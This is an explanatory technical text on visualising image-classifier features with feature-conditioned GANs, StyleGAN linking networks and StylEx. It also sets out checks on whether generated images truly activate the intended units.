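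Shocher and colleagues' generator receives a class label as well as the features, so a castle that appears in every sample may come from the label rather than the features. A GAN meant to explain h should therefore receive only h and noise.

Images also become less realistic as the conditioning layer gets deeper. The Fréchet Inception Distance was 2.89 for images made from the first block, 22.67 for the penultimate layer and 29.34 for the class scores. Raters who saw each image for one second judged 21.6% of the penultimate-layer images to be real, where 50% would mean that they could not tell real images from generated ones. Some of the variation between samples will therefore come from generator errors.

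### Adapting StarGAN to facial-expression features

StarGAN is a GAN that edits pictures. Its generator receives a photograph and a target label, such as "happy", and returns the same face with the new expression. Replacing the label with a feature vector allows StarGAN to be used for feature visualisation. The source photograph then takes the place of the noise, supplying everything that the vector doesn't specify, and the viewer can compare it directly with the output.

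Vielzeuf, Kervadec and colleagues (2018), in *The Many Moods of Emotion*, made this change with a very small vector. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify emotions through a penultimate layer of only three units, each limited to values between −1 and 1. They then ran about 297,000 photographs of faces from the AffectNet collection through it and trained StarGAN on the resulting vectors. The generator's loss is

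L_G = L_adv + λ_reg ‖D_h(G(x, h₂)) − h₂‖² + λ_rec ‖x − G(G(x, h₂), h₁)‖₁

where x is the source photograph, h₁ its own vector, h₂ the requested one and D_h the discriminator's prediction of the vector. The last term changes the expression and then changes it back, and penalises any difference from the original photograph. This discourages the generator from altering the person's identity or the background. Vielzeuf and colleagues raised λ_reg from 1 to 3, because a squared error has a different scale from the classification loss it replaced.

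Two other GANs of the same design served as comparisons, one conditioned on emotion labels and the other on human ratings of arousal (how intense the emotion is) and valence (how pleasant it is). The GAN conditioned on classifier features changed the average colour of the faces least, with an error of 3.4, compared with 7.0 for labels and 6.7 for ratings. It also produced a smooth series of faces when moving gradually from displeasure to pleasure, whereas the GAN conditioned on labels jumped from one expression to the other.

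Vielzeuf and colleagues found the directions in the three-dimensional space that best matched arousal and valence, then generated faces along the direction perpendicular to both, which nobody had labelled. The faces seemed to grow more self-confident, which resembles a third dimension that psychologists call dominance. The evidence is a visual comparison with a set of hand-made faces, so the link to dominance is a hypothesis about the classifier that still needs to be tested.

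A public code repository applies the same idea to larger vectors, with the stated aim of visualising and interpreting a classifier's feature space. It seems to have no accompanying paper or thesis. The code conditions StarGAN on last-layer features from two VGG-Face networks that recognise facial expressions. The example run uses AffectNet photographs 112 pixels wide, vectors of 64 numbers, batches of 16, a million training steps and a weight of 10 on the condition.

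One of its settings appears to replace the squared error with the concordance correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between two sets of numbers. This would suit the task because the loss would penalise activations that respond too weakly. If the activations in the generated images always moved half as far from their average as requested, an ordinary correlation would still be 1, but the concordance coefficient would be 0.8.

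To display the features, the code moves along the first three principal components of the vectors instead of changing one unit at a time. If h̄ is the average vector and v_k the k-th component, a typical traversal uses

h(t) = h̄ + t v_k

for several values of t. An option named "quantiles" suggests that the code takes these values from the range found in real faces. Units that normally rise and fall together then continue to do so, which makes it less likely that the generator receives an impossible combination. The price is that each series of faces shows a mixture of up to 64 units. To connect a raised eyebrow with one of them, the user has to look up which units have large entries in v_k and then edit those separately.

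### When the edited vector is unfamiliar

The generator trains on vectors from real photographs, but feature visualisation needs edited ones. Several of these experiments suggest that the generator may do worse on vectors unlike those it trained on. In Vielzeuf and colleagues' comparison, the measured arousal of the generated faces should have run from −1 to 1. Even the GAN with the widest range, which was conditioned on human ratings, only covered −0.1 to 0.6. Almost none of the training faces had negative arousal, which impaired both the GANs and the network that measured the result. Durall and colleagues found more errors for vectors that lay between two clusters of images. Casanova and colleagues' generator produced worse pictures when the vector came from a painted portrait or another image very unlike ImageNet's photographs.

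A generator can still handle new combinations of inputs. Casanova and colleagues gave a version of their generator the class "camel" and the vector of a snowy scene, and it produced camels in snow, which they believe ImageNet does not contain. This is an easier case than a vector that contains an unusual value, because the label and the vector were each similar to ones used in training.

If the discriminator receives h, training on edited vectors can teach the generator little about the image. Edited vectors only come with generated images, so the discriminator can learn to reject these pairs from the vector alone. For edited vectors, it is better to use a discriminator that receives only the image and to check the activations with the feature loss.

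A few measurements can tell the main failures apart:

- The generator ignores h. Keep z fixed and insert vectors from very different photographs. If the image hardly changes, the condition has too little influence, and a larger λ or mismatched pairs may help.
- The generator ignores z. Keep h fixed and draw new noise. Near-identical images call for an entropy or diversity loss, or for several real images per vector.
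- The edited vector is unfamiliar. Raise the chosen coordinate in small steps and run each image through the classifier. The edit has gone too far once the measured activation stops following the request, or once units that should have stayed the same begin to move.

### Explaining a classifier or making better images

These GANs have similar inputs but different purposes, which affects how much their published results say about feature visualisation.

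| GAN | Condition | What enforces it | Source of variety | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Penultimate layer of a small classifier | Frozen classifier | Noise, with an entropy loss | Image quality |
| Shocher and colleagues | Any of several layers of VGG-16 | Frozen classifier | Noise, with a diversity loss | Image generation and editing |
| Casanova and colleagues | 2,048 features from a ResNet-50 | Discriminator that receives h | Noise, with 50 real images per vector | Image quality |
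| Vielzeuf and colleagues | Three-unit penultimate layer | Discriminator head | Source photograph | Generating facial expressions |

Of the GANs described here, only the one in the public repository was built mainly to explain a classifier. Casanova and colleagues' best-known results use features from a ResNet-50 trained without labels, rather than from a classifier. At a width of 256 pixels, their GAN reached a Fréchet Inception Distance of 15.6 on ImageNet without labels, compared with 32.5 for a diffusion model of the time. With labels and features from an ImageNet classifier, it reached 7.5, slightly better than BigGAN's 8.0. These distances compare the generated images as a group with real photographs, so a GAN could score well even if its images produced the wrong activations.

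The approach is still used where the features are hard to understand. *Generative adversarial networks accurately reconstruct pan-cancer histology* (Howard, Hieromnimon and colleagues, 2024) uses a GAN to turn feature vectors back into microscope images of tumour tissue, because models that analyse such tissue rely on features whose biological meaning is unclear. For ordinary photographs, there seems to be no GAN from 2025 or 2026 conditioned on penultimate activations. *FeatInv* (2025) maps features back to images with a diffusion model instead, and *LeapFactual* (2025) uses flow matching, a related technique, to alter an image so that the classifier's decision changes.

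## Mapping the classifier's features into a StyleGAN

A feature-conditioned GAN must be trained separately for each classifier. Mapping the feature vectors into an existing StyleGAN takes less compute because it only requires training the small mapping network.

### StyleGAN's style space

A traditional generator receives the latent code z at its first layer. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which first passes z through an eight-layer mapping network. The output is a style vector w of 512 numbers, and the space of these vectors is called W. At each layer of the generator, a learned formula turns w into settings that rescale the layer's channels. The settings for early layers control pose and overall shape, and those for late layers control colours and fine texture. W has an advantage over the original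 codes, which must follow a fixed bell-shaped distribution. If the training photographs include no long-haired men, the generator must distort its use of z so that no code produces one, and a straight step in z then changes several properties at once. Style vectors don't have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of this distortion.

For feature visualisation, the GAN also has to cover the classifier's classes. Earlier StyleGANs did well on one kind of image, such as faces, but poorly on ImageNet. *StyleGAN-XL* (Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger, 2022) presents a version trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its mapping network turns 64 random numbers and a class embedding into a single w, which determines both the class and the appearance of the object.

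### Fitting the linking network

*Linking in Style* (Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube, 2024) connects the penultimate layer of a classifier to the latent space W of StyleGAN-XL. The main experiments use a ResNet-50.

1. Generate 5,000 images for each of several classes, keeping the w behind each image. Use only images that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Run the images through the classifier and record the feature vector h of each.
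3. Fit a linear regression that predicts w from h. This is the linking network.
4. Take the feature vector of a new generated image and change one unit.
5. Predict w from the edited vector and generate an image from it.
6. Repeat the last two steps for a series of values between the lowest and highest activations observed for that unit.

The regression has the form

w̃ = A h + b

where w̃ is the predicted style vector, A is a table of 512 × 2,048 weights and b is a list of 512 constants. Because the GAN made the training images, the correct w for each h is known. With photographs, someone would first have to find a style vector that reproduces each one. The same GAN can serve several classifiers.

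Raising unit j by δ changes the prediction by δ times the j-th column of A, so each unit has one fixed direction in W, whatever the starting image. This makes the edits easy to compare but limits what they can show. For example, ResNet-50's unit for lipsticks and wild boars gets a single direction, a compromise between the features of each that accompany high activation in the training images. That direction can look different in different pictures only because the generator is nonlinear.

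The link also introduces errors, so the best baseline for an edited image is the image generated from the unedited vector through the same link. Comparing the two excludes most of these errors.

### Evidence that a linear map is enough

Wehrheim and colleagues first tested whether the two spaces have a similar structure. They repeatedly sampled images from five random ImageNet classes and grouped them in each space with k-means, an algorithm that clusters points by distance without using their labels. The groups matched the true classes to a similar degree in both spaces. They also computed how similar each pair of images was, once from the feature vectors and once from the style vectors. The two sets of similarities were highly correlated.

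Some of this agreement comes from how StyleGAN-XL was trained. Sauer and colleagues initialised its class embeddings with average features from another ImageNet classifier, and they used a classifier to guide the GAN's training. Images of one class therefore have similar style vectors partly because they share an embedding. In the comparison of pairs, when the five classes are as different as a dog and a teapot, the gaps between classes can also produce a high correlation even if the two spaces represent ear length within one breed quite differently.

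A more direct test sends an image through the full cycle. The generator turns w into an image, the classifier turns the image into h, the link turns h into w̃, and the generator makes a second image from w̃. For newly generated test images, the two pictures looked very similar. The error in w was close to zero and significantly smaller than for randomly selected images, and a perceptual distance between the pictures gave the same result. Random images are an easy baseline, though, and a comparison with another image of the same breed would better test whether the link preserves more than the class.

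The best evidence that the link is linear comes from comparing the linear regression with more flexible networks. In their *Supplementary Material*, Wehrheim and colleagues describe two networks with a hidden layer, one of which was also trained to match the ten directions along which style vectors vary most. Neither clearly outperformed the regression for ResNet-50, AlexNet or IP-IRM, a ResNet-50 variant designed to separate its features, but both did better for DenseNet-201. Anyone linking a new classifier can fit both a regression and a network with a hidden layer, then compare their errors on images not used for training.

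### Measuring what changed in the image

With 100 starting images for each of five dog breeds, editing every unit in ResNet-50's penultimate layer gives more than a million image sequences. Wehrheim and colleagues measured the changes automatically in two ways.

The first is segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a part of the object. To draw an ear, the generator must represent where the ear goes, so the segmentation network takes the generator's internal activations as input. It has only three convolutional layers and was trained on five hand-labelled images per class. For dogs, the labels are nose, snout, eyes, ears, tongue, head, body, legs and tail.

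Five measurements describe each part: its area, its brightness, its entropy (a measure of how uneven its surface looks), and the elongation and angle of an ellipse fitted to it. With nine parts, this gives 45 numbers per image. Subtracting the original image's numbers from the edited image's shows, for example, that the ears grew and darkened while the legs stayed the same.

Wehrheim and colleagues checked the segmentation on five more labelled images per class. It worked especially well for fungi, which have only two labels, cap and stem. For other objects, it tended to work better on large and common parts. Most errors were along the object's edges. These errors matter little if they stay the same throughout a sequence, because only changes within the sequence are relevant.

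A bigger problem for finding spurious features is that all nine labels are for parts of the dog. If raising a unit adds grass behind the dog, none of the 45 numbers measures the grass. A study of backgrounds would need background labels.

The second method, point tracking, needs no labels. An algorithm called PUMP finds matching points in the two images. The method uses these pairs to estimate one overall transformation, such as a shift, rotation or change of size, and aligns the images with it. PUMP then runs again, and arrows show how each point's position still differs. Without the alignment, a dog that moved to the right while its ears grew would produce arrows pointing right all over its body, and the growth of the ears would be hard to see.

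The overall transformation also showed that raising unit 278 tended to move the picture towards the lower right, while units 300 and 1312 had no consistent effect of this kind. Tracking works best for changes of shape and position. Segmentation is better at detecting changes of colour, because they move no points.

### How many parts one unit changes

If each unit represented one part, editing it would change one label and leave the others alone. Wehrheim and colleagues measured how close each unit comes to this with label sparsity:

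s = (√k − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂)/(√k − 1)

Here x is the vector of changes in the k labels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the Euclidean length of x. For the areas of the nine dog parts, k is 9. If only the ears change, the ratio ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂ is 1 and s is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. If all nine parts change equally, the ratio is 3 and s is 0. If the ears change by 0.4 and the head by 0.3, the ratio is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and s is 0.8.

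A unit that changes two parts almost equally can therefore have a sparsity of 0.8. The measure also ignores the overall size of the change, so it is only useful alongside that size. For example, changes of 0.04 to the ears and 0.03 to the head also give 0.8.

Wehrheim and colleagues edited all 2,048 units and took the median change in each label over 100 images. A few units had very high sparsity, and their number varied between breeds. Some mainly changed the length of the legs or ears, or the size of the eyes. When the researchers arranged the units by the changes each caused, those for legs and for body occupied separate regions, while those for snout, ears and head overlapped. Some groups of units changed a single part and others a combination of parts.

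This supports only a weak version of the idea that units have single meanings. For each measurement, the changes across units followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, with no separate group of specialised units. Wehrheim and colleagues infer that several units may jointly represent one feature. Relatively few units changed the tongue, while many changed the head. A unit that mainly lengthens the ears may therefore be one of many that do so, and its image sequence shows only part of how the classifier represents ears.

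The images also suggested features other than animal parts. One unit changed a person's apparent gender, and another changed cap size in several classes of fungi. A separate test linked ResNet-50 classifiers of gender or ethnicity to a StyleGAN-XL trained on a different collection of faces. Individual units again produced recognisable changes, so the classifier and the GAN do not need exactly the same training data.

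### Units that affect the class

Wehrheim and colleagues ran the edited images through the classifier to find which units matter for a class. They called a unit class-relevant if editing it changed the probability of the original class by more than 0.15 on average over 100 images.

Most of the class-relevant units were relevant to only one of the five breeds, but a few were shared. Editing the most widely shared unit visibly changed features such as colour and snout length, and could change the predicted class. This unit strongly affected every breed except the Border Collie, for which no unit passed the threshold. Chihuahua, Weimaraner and Pug responded similarly to edits across all the units, but unit 1113 was highly relevant to the Chihuahua and not to the Weimaraner.

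Whether an edit passes the threshold depends on how confident the classifier was at the start. In a classifier with only two classes, if the correct class's score leads by 6 points, its probability is 0.998, and an edit that cuts the lead by 3 lowers it to 0.953. If the lead is only 2 points, the same edit lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.27. Only the second change passes 0.15, although the edit had the same effect on the scores. The Border Collie may therefore look robust because the classifier was very sure of it. Changes in the score would be easier to compare between classes.

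Scores can also show whether an edit changed other units. If a unit's weight implies that the edit should add 0.5 to the "pug" score but the generated image's score rises by 3, most of the increase comes from other units that changed along with it.

### Moving between two classes

The link can also show a combination of units. Wehrheim and colleagues searched for a small change to h that would turn one breed into another. They minimised

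L = −s_target + 0.6 s_original − 10 cos(w̃, w̃_new)

where the scores belong to the edited feature vector, and the last term is the cosine between the predicted style vectors before and after the edit. It keeps the new dog similar to the old one. The search stops when the classifier assigns the generated image to the target class, or after 2,000 steps.

Around the point where the predicted class changed, the probabilities changed abruptly, but consecutive images looked the same to the eye. The measurements, however, showed that between Pug and Chihuahua, the ears grew steadily, while their brightness levelled off after the class had changed. Between Border Collie and Chihuahua, the head, eyes and body became brighter around the change. Different random starting points led to different routes between the same two classes, so one sequence shows only one possible way of crossing the boundary.

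### Limits of the link

Wehrheim and colleagues analysed only generated images and say that the method is not yet easy to apply to photographs, because current generators do not capture the full diversity of real data. They assume that classifiers use many of the features that a GAN can generate. This is plausible, but it doesn't cover features that the GAN cannot generate.

They also focused on similar classes, such as breeds of dog. The link could be trained on more varied classes, but they expect it would then reveal coarser features. If the regression included both dogs and trucks, the largest differences between style vectors would be between the two.

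The method did not work for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. Wehrheim and colleagues attribute this to W not separating the regions of an image, since these networks represent features by region. Other feature visualisation methods have been applied to vision transformers, and *VITAL* (2025) includes two among its test classifiers.

Even where the link works well, editing one unit can also bring in features that usually occur with the one it represents, because the regression learns from images in which they appear together. In principle, a regression on all units separates their effects, because each weight describes the effect of changing one unit while the others stay fixed, but the separation is complete only if the units capture the features perfectly.

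Suppose ear length and snout length each have a variance of 1 among the generated dogs, and a correlation of 0.8. Unit 1 equals ear length plus unrelated variation with a variance of 0.25, and unit 2 equals snout length plus its own unrelated variation with the same variance. The best linear prediction of snout length gives unit 2 a weight of 0.66 and unit 1 a weight of 0.22. For ear length, the weights are swapped. Raising unit 1 by 1 therefore lengthens the ears by 0.66 and the snout by 0.22, although unit 1 does not respond to snouts. Without the unrelated variation, the snout would not change.

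The same thing happens if no unit represents a property. If dogs with long ears tend to stand in sunlight and the feature vector contains nothing about the light, the ear unit becomes a predictor of sunlight. A small error in the full cycle does not rule this out, because test images have the same correlations as the training images, while an edited vector breaks them. For single-unit edits, the main results give the new class probability but not the new activations, which would show whether the intended unit changed and which others changed with it.

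The style space W also mixes properties of the picture. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) found that changing one coordinate of W usually altered several of them. They compared W with StyleSpace, the individual channel settings that the generator computes from w. For a GAN trained on faces, W scored 0.54 and StyleSpace 0.75 on a scale where 1 means every coordinate captures at most one property.

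With ordinary linear regression, predicting the StyleSpace channel settings directly from h gives exactly the same settings as predicting w and converting it, because the settings are a linear function of w plus constants. Predicting them directly could only help with a different kind of fit, such as one that lets each unit affect only a few channels.

### StylEx: training the GAN with the classifier

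*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) uses StyleSpace for a different purpose, to find visible properties that change a classifier's decision, such as glasses for a classifier of perceived age. Its method, StylEx, trains a new StyleGAN2 for each classifier.

An encoder, written Enc, turns a photograph x into a style vector. The generator receives this vector together with the classifier's output C(x), and rebuilds the photograph as x′. The loss is

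L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

L_adv is the adversarial loss, and L_reg keeps the size of changes in the image in proportion to changes in the style vector. The other two terms are

L_rec = ‖x′ − x‖₁ + LPIPS(x′, x) + ‖Enc(x′) − Enc(x)‖₁

L_cls = KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x))

The reconstruction loss L_rec compares the two images by their pixels, by LPIPS (a distance between deep features that was fitted to human judgements) and by their style vectors. L_cls is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the classifier's probabilities for the two images, which is zero when the probabilities are equal. If the classifier gives the photograph a 90% probability of being a cat and the rebuilt image only 60%, L_cls is about 0.31. L_cls discourages the generator from dropping small details that affect the classifier's output.

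After training, a search called AttFind finds the relevant coordinates of StyleSpace for a chosen class:

1. Take a set of images that the classifier does not assign to the class.
2. Change each style coordinate of each image, first up and then down, and record the change in the class score.
3. Average the changes over the images. Discard any coordinate that raises the score on average in both directions.
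4. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
5. Remove the images whose score this change raised by more than a set threshold, and repeat with the rest.

The search ends when it has found the requested number of coordinates or no images remain. Removing images in the fifth step helps it find properties that matter only for some images. To explain one photograph, StylEx can list the coordinates with the largest individual effects on it. It can also add coordinates one by one, choosing the most effective each time, until the classifier's decision changes.

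Lang and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the properties. Participants saw two animations of one property, then chose which of two further animations showed the same property, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study compared their method with one from Wu and colleagues, which picks the coordinates in a standard StyleGAN2 whose average values differ most between the classes. In a separate test on 1,000 images, they measured how often changing up to ten coordinates reversed the classifier's decision.

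| Classifier | Correct answers, StylEx | Correct answers, comparison | Decisions reversed, StylEx | Decisions reversed, GAN trained without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96.0% | 78.3% | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Perceived age | 98.3% | 85.0% | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.6% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 93.3% | 65.0% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Species of wild cat | not tested | not tested | 66.7% | 18.9% |
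| Retinal disease | not tested | not tested | 100% | 0% |

Other participants described each change in one to four words. They all used the word "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. For every StylEx coordinate except one, all the descriptions shared a word.

A property that people can recognise may have little effect on the classifier's decision. For the leaves, people recognised the comparison method's properties almost as well as StylEx's, but changing those properties reversed only 14.6% of decisions. The figure for cats and dogs was low because the two animals differ in so many ways that ten changes were too few; 40 changes reversed 94% of decisions.

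The last column also matters for *Linking in Style*. The GAN for retinal images produced only healthy eyes when it was trained without the classifier. No link to such a GAN could show a unit that detects the disease, however accurate the regression was. A classifier did guide StyleGAN-XL's training, but for ImageNet classes in general, so StyleGAN-XL may not be able to generate every detail that a particular classifier uses.

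StylEx does not show what a chosen unit responds to, because neither its loss nor its search involves individual units. The generator learns to preserve the classifier's output, and the search, AttFind, measures only the class score. Adding glasses may change hundreds of penultimate units, some of which raise the score while others lower it, and StylEx measures only their combined effect. A unit may never influence the result if its weight for the class is small or other units cancel its effect.

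AttFind could measure the activation of a chosen unit instead of the class score, and would then find style coordinates that raise it. But L_cls preserves only what affects the classifier's output, so the GAN might still be unable to generate what the unit detects. Training would therefore also need a feature loss on the penultimate layer.

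## Checking that the intended feature is active

A generator asked for a high activation may not produce an image that has one, and even when the activation is high, it may come from something people cannot see. The following checks are listed roughly in order of increasing effort.

| Check | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|
| Run the finished image through the target classifier again | The generator ignored the request, or saving the image changed the result |
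| Compare the activation with its range on real images | The activation is ordinary, or higher than any photograph produces |
| Compare with control images made without the edit | The generator's images activate the unit anyway |
| Measure the other units | The edit changed much more than the chosen feature |
| Request several levels | The result is a coincidence at one setting |
| Mask the suspected region and measure again | Another part of the picture activates the unit |
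| Repeat after small crops and blur, and on a separately trained classifier | The activation comes from a fragile pattern that people cannot see |

### Measuring the finished image

The first check should measure the feature's activation on the saved image file that people will look at. A generator outputs continuous pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores only 256 levels for each colour, and compression removes further detail. If the activation drops when the saved file goes through the classifier's usual resizing and cropping, part of the original activation came from details that the file has lost. This check matters most for feature-conditioned GANs and linking networks, because they make an image without measuring its activation. The cycle test in *Linking in Style* does not replace this check, because it used unedited vectors.

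Whether a measured activation is high depends on the unit's usual range. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) sets each unit's threshold at the top 1% of its activations on reference images and reports the share of generated images that exceed it. Its images are generated from text descriptions, but the measure works with any generator. About 1% of the reference images exceed the threshold by definition, so a share of 60% is a strong result, while 2% is barely above the baseline.

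A value far above the natural range is also a warning. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, modified a ResNet-50 by adding computations that stay at zero for every training photograph and switch on only at activations higher than photographs produce. Activation maximisation in pixels routinely reaches these activations, so the images for all 512 units in one layer came out nearly identical, although the classifier's accuracy on photographs did not change. An ordinary classifier is unlikely to contain such computations, but it was not trained on activations this high, so its response to them may not be meaningful.

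### Comparing with images made without the edit

Generated images can activate a classifier differently from real photographs even when they show the same things, so real photographs are not a sufficient comparison. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) paired photographs of scenes with images generated by Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, to contain the same objects. They compared the activations in a 64-unit layer near the end of a scene classifier.

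For units whose label matched an object in the scene, the photograph gave the higher activation in 66% of comparisons when Stable Diffusion worked from text alone and 74% when it started from the photograph. In another comparison, the photograph gave the higher activation more than 92% of the time, but the units were all already near their maximum for the photograph, so almost any second image would have scored lower.

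A GAN may behave differently from Stable Diffusion, but the result is still a good reason to use images the same generator makes from the unedited vector as controls.

Any selection applied to the generated images has to be applied to the controls too. If someone makes 20 images and keeps the one with the highest activation, that image will typically be near the 97th percentile even if all 20 have nothing to do with the unit. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, tries each generated image at many rotations because some of these neurons respond only to edges at a particular angle. It also puts randomly chosen photographs through the same procedure. Their predicted responses stayed near the median, so trying many rotations did not by itself explain the high responses to the generated images.

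### Measuring the other units

An edit that raises the chosen unit along with half the layer has not isolated a feature. Specificity is how far the chosen feature changes compared with the features that were meant to stay the same. Since units have different scales, it helps to express each change in standard deviations:

d_j = (median of h_j in the edited images − median of h_j in the controls) / σ_j

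where σ_j is the standard deviation of unit j across real photographs. The result to report is d for the chosen unit next to the largest changes among the others.

Some of those changes will be due to chance. If activations vary as much among generated images as among photographs, and 100 edited images are compared with 100 controls made from independent noise, the most affected of the 2,047 other units will shift by roughly 0.6 standard deviations by chance alone. Using the same noise samples for both groups usually reduces this shift. Other changes are legitimate, since adding grass to an image raises every unit that responds to grass. A low specificity therefore means that the images show more than one unit's contribution, but not always that the edit failed.

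A related measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen unrelated image does. It is 0.5 if the unit does not distinguish the two groups and 1 if it always does. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses AUC because a unit with a high mean activation on the generated images may be just as active on many others.

Choosing by activation alone can reduce specificity. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) used brain scans to compare ways of choosing voxels (small volumes of the brain) that respond to a concept. Ranking voxels by activation gave some of the highest activation scores, but in every subject, a method that ranked them by specificity did better on images without the concept.

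An image can activate the intended unit while producing activations in earlier layers that differ from those of photographs. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations of feature visualisations with those of photographs of the same class throughout the network Inception-V1. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 on average and two photographs of different classes score 0. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0. In these layers, an image made for the "cat" unit was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third.

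The visualisations came from the pixel-based method of *Feature Visualization*. Images from a GAN might do better on the test because they look more like photographs, but this needs to be measured. Geirhos and colleagues describe their test as necessary but not sufficient, so failing it is evidence against a method, but passing it does not prove that the images are trustworthy.

### Requesting several levels

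If the generator has learned what the unit responds to, the measured activation should rise with the requested activation. A single edited image could have a high activation by chance, but a steady rise over five or six levels, repeated with several noise samples, is much less likely to happen by chance.

The images become less typical as the level rises, even with a perfect generator. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out what a perfect generator would produce. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation for image x. Among all distributions with a given average activation, the one closest to p (as measured by the KL divergence) is

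q(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z

Here β grows with the requested average, and Z makes the total probability one. Images with high activations become more likely, but no image's probability falls to zero.

Zhou and colleagues compared this with the common practice of keeping only images above a threshold. They used an artificial two-dimensional example and set both methods to the same average activation. The table gives each distribution's distance from the natural one, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

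| Average activation | Gradual weighting | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

The gradual method stays closer to natural images at every level, and its results change less when the level changes slightly. The formula also implies that if a unit's activations follow a bell curve, raising their average by d standard deviations requires a divergence of d²/2, so a shift of three standard deviations requires nine times the divergence of a shift of one.

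A natural image can still contain things unrelated to the feature. In the formula, two images with the same activation keep the relative probability they had in p. If 80% of the photographs at some activation level contain a fence, then 80% of the ideal images at that level will too, whether or not the unit responds to fences. A smooth response to the requested level therefore cannot show which part of the image the unit responds to.

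### Masking the suspected region

Masking tests whether the suspected region activates the unit by covering or replacing that region and measuring the unit again. *LINE* uses an image-editing model to remove the object named in a unit's description without changing the rest of the photograph. Removing a volcano lowered the activation of unit 1564 in ResNet-50's penultimate layer to nearly zero, and removing a steam train did the same for unit 549. The editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or introduced artefacts, so an unexpected result can come from a bad edit rather than a wrong description.

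A simpler mask, such as a grey rectangle over part of a lawn, may lower an activation just by making the picture look unusual. Masking an equally large region elsewhere in the picture gives a baseline for this effect. It also helps to try more than one replacement for the masked region, such as concrete, bare soil and a heavy blur.

If the unit's activation drops when a region is removed, the activation depends on that region in that picture, but the region may not be enough to activate the unit by itself. Pasting the region into an image without the feature tests whether it is enough. Neither test distinguishes visible grass from a faint pattern in the same pixels, because both tests move or remove the two together.

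### Activation through patterns that people cannot see

The main problem with this approach is that a search or a feature loss rewards any pixel change that raises the activation, including changes far too small to notice. An input of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. Suppose that moving one value across its full range would change a unit's activation by only 0.002, and that these effects add up. Shifting every value by one level out of 255, each in the direction that raises the activation, would then raise it by about 1.2 without visibly changing the image.

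Searching the input of a generator trained on photographs avoids many such patterns, but a generator trained *through* another network can learn to produce them. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) documents such a case. CycleGAN trains one generator to turn aerial photographs into maps and a second to turn the maps back into photographs, with a loss that penalises any difference from the original. Black dots on a white roof in the original photograph reappeared in the reconstruction, although the map showed plain grey there.

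The first generator had encoded the missing details in a faint, fine-grained pattern. Random noise with a standard deviation of 3/256 of the pixel range disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed it. The two generators trained together, so the second could learn to decode the pattern. A frozen classifier cannot learn to decode such a pattern, but ordinary classifiers are already sensitive to small patterns. The adapted StarGAN for facial expressions has a similar reconstruction term in its loss, so the same problem could occur there.

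Scores that depend on a classifier are easy to inflate in the same way. In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) adjusted the pixels of GAN images along the gradient of the Inception network, which computes the score. After up to 100 small steps per image, the set scored about 900 out of a possible 1,000, but the images looked no more natural than before.

The clearest measurements come from diffusion models. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) edited photographs so that a classifier would assign them to a similar class, for instance turning a cheetah into a leopard. They then tested the edited images on other classifiers trained on ImageNet. In some runs, they also steered the edits with a robust classifier. Each edit step in these runs followed the robust classifier's gradient as closely as possible while staying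 within 30 degrees of the gradient of the classifier under study.

| Classifier under study | Robust classifier helped | Edits it put in the new class | Edits other classifiers put there |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | 98% | 3–10% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 99% | 32–43% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | It was the robust classifier | 84% | 66–76% |
| AlexNet with random weights | No | 0% | 0–4% |
| AlexNet with random weights | Yes | 0% | 14–23% |

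Almost all the edits in the first row produce the intended result in AlexNet, but most do not produce it in any of the other classifiers. Väth and colleagues interpret such gaps partly as evidence that classifiers can change their decisions because of features that do not define the class. On that view, the hidden pattern is part of what AlexNet learned. It is still useless in a picture meant for people, who will attribute the activation to whatever they can see.

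### Testing for hidden patterns

Small crops, blur and recompression are simple tests for hidden patterns, which often depend on exact pixel values. Blur also weakens real fur and grass, so the drop in activation needs a baseline, such as the drop for real photographs that start at the same activation. If blur lowers the unit's activation by 10% for photographs and by 70% for generated images, most of the activation in the generated images probably came from fine patterns that photographs do not contain. The test is less informative if the generator was trained with blur and crops, because it may have learned to produce patterns that survive them.

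Checking images with a separately trained classifier is a stronger test. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which introduced the MACO prior, scores images partly by how consistent they are with other pre-trained classifiers. It also uses the network's intermediate layers to measure how far each image is from real photographs of its class. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses both scores and computes the first with six additional classifiers.

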